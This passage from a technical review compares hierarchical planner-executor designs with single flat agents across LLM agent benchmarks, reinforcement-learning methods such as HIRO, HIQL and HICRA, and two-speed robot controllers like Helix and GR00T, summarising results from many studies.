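The program that executes a plan must also follow the plan's structure. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that separating planning from execution isn't enough if one generic loop executes every type of plan. Such a loop had particular trouble preserving the structure of hierarchical plans. When the program enforced the structure, hierarchical execution was best for some combinations of model and benchmark, and other kinds of plan were best for others. Hierarchical execution generally took more model calls.

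### Dividing a fixed number of tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Suppose a planner reads the full context C and sends a message M to a worker, which tries to find the correct answer Y. Anything the worker can do with M, a single agent can do with C, because it could write the same message to itself and answer from that. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality:

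I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The argument assumes that the agent uses its whole context perfectly. It also leaves out the computation needed to extract the answer, which a good message could reduce.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require combining several facts. In the divided system, a planner broke each question into ordered steps, workers handled the steps in turn, and a final call combined the results. Both systems had the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

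| Thinking tokens | One agent | Planner and workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% |

The divided system outperformed the single agent only with 100 tokens, which left too little room for useful reasoning in either system. A shortage of tokens doesn't explain its losses. With a 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about twice as much visible reasoning when divided, but the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the divided system missed, compared with 72 the other way round. The workers considered more people, places and things, but tended to drift away from the question.

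The experiments also give some evidence that a fresh context helps. When random words replaced 30% of the context, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the divided system did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to the clutter of a long task, narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it.

### Tasks that suit an orchestrator

These questions required no tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that use tools and respond to the results. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the design closest to a planner and executors, an orchestrator assigns subtasks to workers, checks their results and combines them.

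| Tasks | One agent | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The financial tasks divide naturally among workers. To research a merger, one worker can read news about regulation while another studies company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these one at a time, and in the recorded example it didn't search widely enough.

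Crafting has few parts that can be separated. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall in three turns. The divided system assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every worker could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used tokens.

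Most of the gain on financial research doesn't depend on an orchestrator. Agents that worked separately, with a final step that only joined their outputs, achieved a relative gain of 57% over a single agent, compared with 81% for the orchestrated version. Having several workers search in parallel, each with its own context, may therefore matter more than having a planner guide them.

A stronger planner doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, the weak orchestrator and strong workers also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%.

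Kim and colleagues report matching reasoning tokens at an average of 4,800 per trial, but the orchestrated systems must have used about three times as many tokens in total as the single agents. Overall success rates were almost the same (46.3% and 46.6%), yet the orchestrated systems achieved about a third as much success per 1,000 tokens. They also took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents. On most tasks, the extra tokens brought no benefit.

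The study also derives a rule of thumb that extra agents help when a single agent scores below about 45% and hurt when it scores above. The threshold is the point where two estimated effects cancel out, and it is very uncertain. One effect, the general benefit of adding agents, was estimated at 0.040 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could be zero or negative. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged well below 45%, yet the orchestrator made results worse.

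### Conversations with a customer

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with a language model playing the customer. In their divided system, an orchestrator plans and talks to the customer, a database agent calls the tools, and an adviser checks company policy. All three use the same model and share a token limit of four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's token use per conversation.

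The divided system did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's main technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 points. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on the telecoms tasks fell from 91.3% to 10.7%. The rule predicted that dividing the work would help in two of the combinations, but success fell by 13 and 22 points in those two. The policy adviser didn't measurably reduce wrong changes to the database.

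About three-quarters of the loss came from conversations that ran out of tokens. Without a token limit, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did as well on the telecoms tasks with the work divided as it did alone, but used 5.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5 nano still did 10 points worse with the work divided. Customers reveal information gradually, so the orchestrator can't divide the task in advance and has to plan again before each new assignment.

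Yang and Shi also ran a control to separate the effect of planning from that of using several agents. A single agent writes a plan, reviews it and then acts, all in one context and under the same token limit as the multi-agent system.

| Model and company | One agent | One agent, plan and review | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecoms | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, telecoms | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
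| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Explicit planning made no clear difference in any row. On the telecoms tasks, splitting the same work among agents lowered success considerably. This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of dividing the work, but the control also had the advantage of seeing the tool definitions while planning, which the orchestrator couldn't do.

As a result, the orchestrator often gave orders that the database agent couldn't follow as written. Of 2,744 orders to change data, only 25% went through as issued. Another 13% named tools that don't exist, 19% used the wrong argument names, and the database agent refused or diverted 41%. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the tool definitions raised the share carried out as issued to 72%, or 13 of 18 orders. Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this change, so an orchestrator that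 sees the definitions might lose less. All six models were also small or low-cost, and stronger models might coordinate better.

### Long chains and impossible tasks

A separate planner can still help with some jobs. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner-executor system that used the same model and tools, so a stronger planner model can't explain any difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the planner-executor system did slightly better overall, at 74.8%. With the stronger Opus 4.6, it did worse than the single agent on tasks in GitLab, a code-management platform, and cost $1.41 per task instead of $1.22.

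The planner-executor system improved on 24 tasks in the business program ERPNext, and 13 of these came from templates for hard tasks that chain several dependent subtasks. The crafting tasks also had dependent steps, but the system did worse on them. They may have been too short to benefit, since a planner has almost nothing to keep track of in three turns. The planner-executor system also used more computation, which may explain some of its gains.

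Planners can save tokens by rejecting impossible tasks before any work begins. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), a system with Qwen-122B as planner used 1,200 to 1,300 tokens before stopping, while the same model as a single agent used 2,400. With DeepSeek, the system with a planner used 1,600 tokens and the single agent used 3,000. Systems with capable planners also detected impossible tasks more reliably. A single agent required to check whether a task is possible before using any tools might do just as well, because the saving comes from checking early.

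### One model that chooses when to run its code

A single model can also learn to make both high-level and low-level decisions. A language model solving a maths problem can write code for a program to run. Usually the program runs each block as soon as the model finishes writing it. If a block only defines a function for later use, the program returns nothing, and the model may stop early or invent a result.

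*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* separates writing code from running it. The model can keep reasoning after it writes code, and when it produces a special execution token, all the code written since the last execution runs. In a sample of 768 responses, unexpected output interrupted 4.98% when code ran immediately and 0.68% when the model chose when to run it.

The method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each problem several times, and training makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse answers less likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues wanted the model to learn as if a separate controller decided when to run the code, without having to add one.

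In an ordinary language model, the execution token shares a probability distribution with words. Suppose it has a probability of 0.2, and two possible words have 0.6 and 0.2. If running the code leads to a correct answer, training raises the execution token's score and lowers each word's score in proportion to its probability. The more likely word's score falls three times as much, so the ratio between the two words' probabilities drops below three to one, although the code's success is no evidence about which word is better. With a separate controller, the ratio would not change. The new method adds a term to the training loss that cancels this side effect.

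Cancelling it exactly requires a weight of 1 on the added term, but weights of 0.001 and 0.01 worked best. The trained model is therefore far from equivalent to one with a separate controller, and the theory doesn't fully explain its results. The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems. SimpleTIR is an earlier training method that differs from the new one only in its loss when the model chooses the moment.

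| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleTIR, code runs immediately | 41.9% | 59.8% | 62.0% |
| SimpleTIR, model chooses when | 44.6% | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| Separate controller | 44.0% | 56.6% | 62.2% |
| Implicit Hierarchical GRPO | 46.6% | 63.8% | 66.3% |

Letting the model choose raised SimpleTIR's scores by about two or three points, and the new loss added a similar amount. But with DAPO, another training method, letting the model choose lowered the scores of the two smaller models.

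One model does everything in one context, so these gains can't come from a stronger planner or a fresh context. Having a separate controller decide when to run code led to lower scores than leaving the decision to the model, at all three sizes. But this decision is much narrower than planning, because it determines when the model gets feedback and doesn't set a goal for the next several steps.

### Planning phrases in reinforcement learning

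Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to planning in the text of models' reasoning in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. They, a different group from HRM's designers, classify phrases such as "let's try a different approach" as planning and everything else, including arithmetic and algebra, as execution. To find planning phrases automatically, they collect phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, group those with similar meanings, and keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions. A phrase could be common only because it is stock wording, so this method may pick up some phrases that don't guide the reasoning.

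Wang, Xu and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning, the models they studied usually became confident about execution tokens early. The models' planning phrases then became more varied as their accuracy rose and their solutions grew longer. The researchers conclude that models first master routine steps and then improve mainly by learning to plan. The early phase was short or absent in some stronger models. Longer solutions also use more computation, so the link between varied planning and accuracy doesn't establish that planning caused the improvement.

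Their training method, hierarchy-aware credit assignment (HICRA), tests the idea more directly. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit A, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that problem. HICRA changes the credit for planning tokens to

A + 0.2 |A|

A planning token's credit rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in a successful answer, and from −0.5 to −0.4 in a failed one. Planning phrases therefore get extra credit whether or not the answer is right, which may simply teach the model to write more of them.

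With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HICRA scored 73.1% on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, while GRPO scored 68.5%. On a set of olympiad problems, HICRA scored 72.0% and GRPO 72.7%. With Llama-3.1-8B, HICRA scored slightly higher than GRPO on four of six tests and slightly lower on the other two.

Longer solutions alone don't produce the larger gains. Wang, Xu and colleagues also trained a model to make more varied choices at every token, and its solutions became much longer but not consistently more accurate. A stricter control would apply HICRA's boost to an equal number of tokens outside the planning phrases. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would have little to do with planning.

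The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) suggests that the same approach could suit agents, whose strategic decisions differ more clearly from their routine actions. In a planner-executor system, training could identify planning tokens by which component produced them, without a list of common phrases.

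## Reinforcement learning and robots with slow and fast controllers

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose them, to earn more reward. A walking robot may need hundreds of joint movements to earn any reward, so researchers have long tried splitting the policy into a high-level policy that chooses where to go and a low-level policy that moves the joints. The designer assigns these roles in advance, often by giving each policy its own reward, whereas HRM's modules have to develop their roles during training.

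### Subgoals and options

Dayan and Hinton's feudal learning (1993) is an early version of this hierarchy, in which a high-level policy picks a subgoal and a low-level policy picks actions to reach it. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) explains that the low-level policy is rewarded only for reaching the subgoal, even if the subgoal was a bad choice. The high-level policy has to learn which subgoals are worth setting from the task's own reward.

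Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed a more general idea, the option. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. "Walk to the door" could start anywhere in a room and end at the doorway. A controller picks an option, waits for it to end and picks another. The duration of an option can therefore vary, whereas many systems with subgoals set a new subgoal every k steps.

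Suppose an agent stands at square 0 of a long corridor. It moves one square left or right at each step and is rewarded only for reaching square 12. If it moves at random, its chance of getting there in 12 steps is 1 in 4,096, because every move must be to the right.

Now suppose a high-level policy sets a subgoal every four steps, either four squares to the left or four to the right. At each step, the low-level policy's reward is minus its distance from the subgoal. With a subgoal at square 4, walking straight there gives rewards of −3, −2, −1 and 0, for a total of −6. If the first step is to the left, the best possible total is −14. Once the low-level policy has learned to reach its subgoals, the agent needs only three random high-level choices to the right, which has a 1 in 8 chance of happening.

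Subgoals also help the agent learn from a success. A common method estimates the value of each square from the value of the next one. The first successful run raises only the estimate for square 11, the second also raises the estimate for square 10, and the estimate for square 0 doesn't rise until the twelfth. The high-level policy makes decisions only at squares 0, 4 and 8, so its estimate for square 0 rises on the third run.

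A flat agent could get both benefits without a high-level policy. It could make each random choice last four steps, and it could use multi-step rewards, estimating a square's value from the rewards over the next four steps plus the value of the square it then reaches.

| Agent | Chance of reaching the goal in 12 random steps | Successful runs until the estimate at the start rises |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 in 4,096 | 12 |
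| Subgoals every four steps | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| Flat, with four-step choices and four-step rewards | 1 in 8 | 3 |

Subgoals can also rule out the best behaviour. If the agent has to stop at square 10, subgoals four squares apart will never let it. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, use a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric (2017) to describe this trade-off. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Over T steps, an agent that learns to choose among fixed options has

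regret = regret in choosing options + T · (V* − V*_options)

Here V* is the best reward per step that any policy can achieve, and V*_options is the best that these options allow. The first term is usually smaller than a flat agent's regret, because there are fewer decisions to learn. The second term keeps growing for as long as the agent runs, unless the options can reproduce the best policy.

### Separating the possible benefits

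If an agent can observe everything relevant to its task, some flat policy is at least as good as any hierarchical one, so a hierarchy can help only by making a good policy easier to find. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated how it does so, using a simulated four-legged robot in four tasks. The robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target in the open, and push a small block to a target in a maze.

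The best hierarchical method, HIRO, set a new target position for the robot every 10 steps. It performed well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million training steps, with or without multi-step rewards.

High-level decisions last longer than ordinary actions and are more meaningful for the task. For example, a position in a maze is a better measure of progress than the force on a joint. Either difference could help the agent explore or help it learn from the experience it has collected, so there are four possible explanations for any benefit from the hierarchy.

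Nachum and colleagues first varied how long each high-level decision lasted, separately for training and for exploration. The length mattered little in training as long as it was more than one step, but longer decisions helped exploration on three of the four tasks. HIRO often made some progress even when it chose a new subgoal at every step, so duration alone did not explain its lead.

They also trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. In each training batch, 30% of the experience came from HIRO and 70% from the shadow agent. The shadow agent had to learn to control joint forces directly, but HIRO had done much of the exploring for it. With multi-step rewards, it did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the U-shaped corridor. Meaningful high-level actions therefore did little to make learning easier once the agent had good experience to learn from.

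Finally, Nachum and colleagues tested two ways for flat agents to explore. In Explore & Exploit, one policy learned to earn the task's reward and another learned to reach random positions. The program kept one of them in control for several steps, then chose again, picking the exploring policy 20% of the time. In Switching Ensemble, five policies learned the main task, and the program put a random one in charge for several steps at a time. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on pushing the block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short on pushing the obstacle aside.

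Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from better exploration, which flat agents could also achieve. Multi-step rewards accounted for much of the rest. The flat methods still kept some features of a hierarchy, since they used several policies and let each one act for a while, but no policy set goals for another. Merging the policies into one network with several outputs made HIRO and both flat methods perform worse, whereas sharing a network reduced performance only slightly on HRM's puzzles.

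The study covered only hierarchies with fixed intervals, and the researchers decided in advance that the subgoals would be positions. The study did not test whether low-level skills transfer to new tasks, which is another common argument for hierarchy.

### Later evidence on exploration

Matthews and colleagues found a similar pattern in NetHack, a dungeon game that takes successful human players 10,000 to 100,000 turns. Their controller chooses weights for five rewards, such as discovering new parts of the map, eating, and returning to an earlier level. The low-level policy then acts to maximise the weighted sum for up to 128 steps. This agent improved more slowly than the other agents at first, but overtook them after about 5 billion training steps and was still ahead at 40 billion.

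To test whether the controller helped with long-term planning, Matthews and colleagues varied its discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and with 0.9995 it counts for 95%. The factor had little effect on the hierarchical agent, which beat a flat agent set to 0.9995 even when its controller was set close to 0.99. More likely, the controller helps because changing the weights makes the agent try more varied behaviour.

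Exploration can't explain every success, however. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't explore. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, examined HIQL, a hierarchical method that works well in this setting. In a large maze for the four-legged robot, HIQL succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat method that estimated values the same way.

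They give two reasons. The first is that a nearby subgoal makes the better action easier to identify. Suppose a reward in the corridor loses 10% of its value with each step. If the goal is four squares away, a step towards it is worth 0.14 more than a step away from it. If the goal is 100 squares away, the difference is about 0.000006, which even a small error in the estimates would hide. The second reason is that recordings contain more good examples of reaching nearby places than distant ones. When Zhou and Kao used subgoals only to improve a flat policy's estimates, its success rate rose to 55%, so the first reason explains only part of the gap.

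They then trained a flat policy to imitate a low-level policy that had learned to reach nearby subgoals. During training, the method takes subgoals from the recordings and gives more weight to those that bring the agent closer to its goal. Once trained, the flat policy receives only the final goal. It matched or beat HIQL in most of the tests. In the largest maze, it succeeded 73% of the time with the four-legged robot and 35% with a humanoid, compared with 65% and 12% for HIQL. On these tasks, the agent benefited from training on subgoals but did not need a planner to set them afterwards.

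Harder tasks may still need a hierarchy. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on up to a billion recorded steps. Multi-step rewards helped flat policies on many tasks, but hierarchical policies helped on a different set, which included moving eight cubes into place. The standard flat methods failed completely on that task, even with the most data. Only a method that combined multi-step rewards with a hierarchy made real progress on all four of the hardest tasks. With three cubes, Zhou and Kao's flat policy succeeded 4% of the time and HIQL 3%, so the results from mazes may not carry over to eight cubes.

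### Planning with short-range and long-range predictions

A robot can also plan with a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system with a long-range model, which predicts the result of a whole stretch of movement, and a short-range model, which predicts the result of a single action. The high-level planner searches for a few stretches of movement that would end close to the state shown in a picture of the goal. The first predicted state becomes the subgoal, and the low-level planner searches for motor actions that would reach it.

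The table compares this system with flat planners that use the same kind of short-range model. The first three tasks used a real robot arm. In the other two, a simulated agent had to push a T-shaped object into place.

| Task | Flat planner | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and move a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push the T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
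| Push the T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |

To move a cup, the arm first has to reach for it, which can take the arm further from its position in the goal picture. The flat planner tries to match that picture directly, so it never makes the detour. The long-range model is also more accurate at predicting further ahead. It predicts two seconds ahead in one step, while the short-range model needs up to 16 steps and its errors build up. On the T-pushing task, making the flat model larger did not bring its performance up to that of the hierarchical planner.

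This is good evidence for subgoals, and it fits the argument that they shorten a search. It isn't evidence for slow updates, because both planners on the robot arm replanned at every step and differed in how far ahead they looked. Also, not every single-level system failed. A robot model trained on about 77 times as much data and given its goals in words moved the cup 68% of the time and the box 36%.

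### A controller that acts on a model's internal states

In all these systems, the designer decides what a subgoal is or how long it lasts. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues instead looked for subgoals that a network had already learned (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, 2025). They trained sequence models to predict the next action in recordings of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. One set of recordings came from a simple grid and the other from the simulated four-legged robot. The recordings did not identify the subgoals.

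In the grid, a simple probe could still read the current subgoal from the model's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. To test whether the model used this information, Kobayashi and colleagues changed the numbers halfway through the network:

e ← e + U e

Here e is the residual stream at one moment, and U is a table of numbers trained for one subgoal. With the table for "go to blue" in place, the model produced all the movements needed to reach blue. Switching tables in the right order solved tasks longer than any in the recordings.

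The researchers then replaced the hand-picked tables with a metacontroller, a second network that learns to produce them. It turns a short code, z, into a table U, and updates the code at each step t using a gate, β, between 0 and 1:

z_t = β_t · (new code) + (1 − β_t) · z_{t−1}

When β is 0, the old code stays in place and the model keeps pursuing the same subgoal. When β is 1, a new code replaces it. STRM mixes old and new values with the same formula, but its rates don't depend on the state of the puzzle, whereas this gate learns when to open. While learning from recordings, the metacontroller receives the whole sequence, including future steps, but a penalty limits how much of that information it can pass on through the code. Training did not directly reward infrequent switching, yet the gate stayed almost closed for long stretches and opened when the recorded agent changed subgoals.

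For new tasks, a policy that uses only past information takes over choosing the codes, and reinforcement learning trains only that policy. Kobayashi and colleagues call this internal RL. The agent earned a reward only for completing the whole sequence. An ordinary sequence model, choosing one action at a time, completed it by chance about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had almost no rewarded attempts to learn from. Internal RL reached a high success rate in both settings.

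One ablation, which bears on Nachum and colleagues' conclusion, kept the gate open all the time, so the agent chose a new code at every step. The agent still succeeded fairly often at the start, so it was exploring well enough to find rewards, but it failed to improve within a million episodes. Holding each code for longer therefore seems to have helped the agent work out which choices had led to success, in addition to any help with exploration. Training the metacontroller and the sequence model together from scratch also failed, usually because the gate opened once at the beginning and never again.

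Kobayashi and colleagues built these tasks out of subgoals, so a method that finds subgoals was unusually likely to work. They urge caution for this reason and have not yet tried internal RL on a large language model.

### Why robots use two speeds

Many recent robots combine a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with a faster policy that controls the motors. Figure's Helix (2025), which controls humanoid robots, has a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that runs 7 to 9 times a second and an 80-million-parameter motor policy that runs 200 times a second. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025) has 2.2 billion parameters, including 1.34 billion in a vision-language model that runs 10 times a second. Its motor module produces actions 120 times a second. In both systems, the slow part sends the fast part lists of numbers, as in HRM.

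In Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot (2025), the high-level model passes short written instructions to the low-level one instead. Each model has about 3 billion parameters, and the high-level one writes a new instruction about once a second or whenever a person speaks. Google's first Gemini Robotics model (2025) ran its large network in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot, giving about 50 actions a second. Figure's Helix 02 (2026) adds a third controller, which runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

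A robot with a large model on board needs a faster controller for its motors, even if splitting control this way does not improve its decisions. A motor policy that issues 200 commands a second has five milliseconds to produce each one, while a model that runs eight times a second takes 125 milliseconds.

### Comparisons with a single robot policy

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a planner improves decisions. The low-level policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The flat version receives the whole task as its instruction. In the hierarchical versions, a Gemini model breaks the task into shorter instructions. The basic hierarchy consults Gemini at fixed intervals and gives it raw images. The best hierarchy lets Gemini reason before answering, describes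 the scene in words, uses experience from earlier attempts, and changes the instruction when a detector signals that the current step is complete.

| Tasks | Flat policy | Basic hierarchy | Best hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Long | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Indirect instructions | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Real robot, fruit placed correctly | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

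Each simulated score covers 1,000 attempts, so chance explains little of the difference. However, the best hierarchy in simulation was told which objects were touching, which a real robot would have to infer. The real-robot version did not receive this information and still did best, though over only five trials. The ranking was the same with different models and a different simulator, where the flat policy scored 43.3%, the basic hierarchy 70.0% and the best hierarchy 83.8%.

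These comparisons show that adding a planner helps on long or indirect tasks, but not that dividing a fixed amount of computation between a planner and an executor helps, because the flat policy had no access to Gemini. Hu and colleagues say the flat policy was weaker because it trained mostly on short movements and because learning to control a robot tends to damage the reasoning ability of the language model it started from. A separate planner keeps that ability intact. They acknowledge that a perfect robot policy would hardly need a planner.

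The planner's size made little difference. With reasoning turned on, the smallest Gemini model did about as well as the largest, and in the second set of tests a planner with 4 billion parameters scored 76.0% and one with 32 billion scored 73.3%. The low-level policy mattered more. Training it further on a single instruction made it worse at following others, and the whole system's score fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. Kim and colleagues found something similar in teams of language models, where strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one.

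Hu and colleagues also varied how long the robot followed each instruction before consulting the planner again. Shorter intervals generally gave better results, so the planner's slowness was a disadvantage in these tests. They still recommend four to eight seconds because this saves computation with little loss of performance. Changing the instruction when a step was complete worked better than having the planner predict how long the step would take. But nothing in the scenes moved by itself, and they assumed that delays did not matter. The tests therefore don't cover tasks such as catching a ball, where a robot would depend much more on its fast controller.
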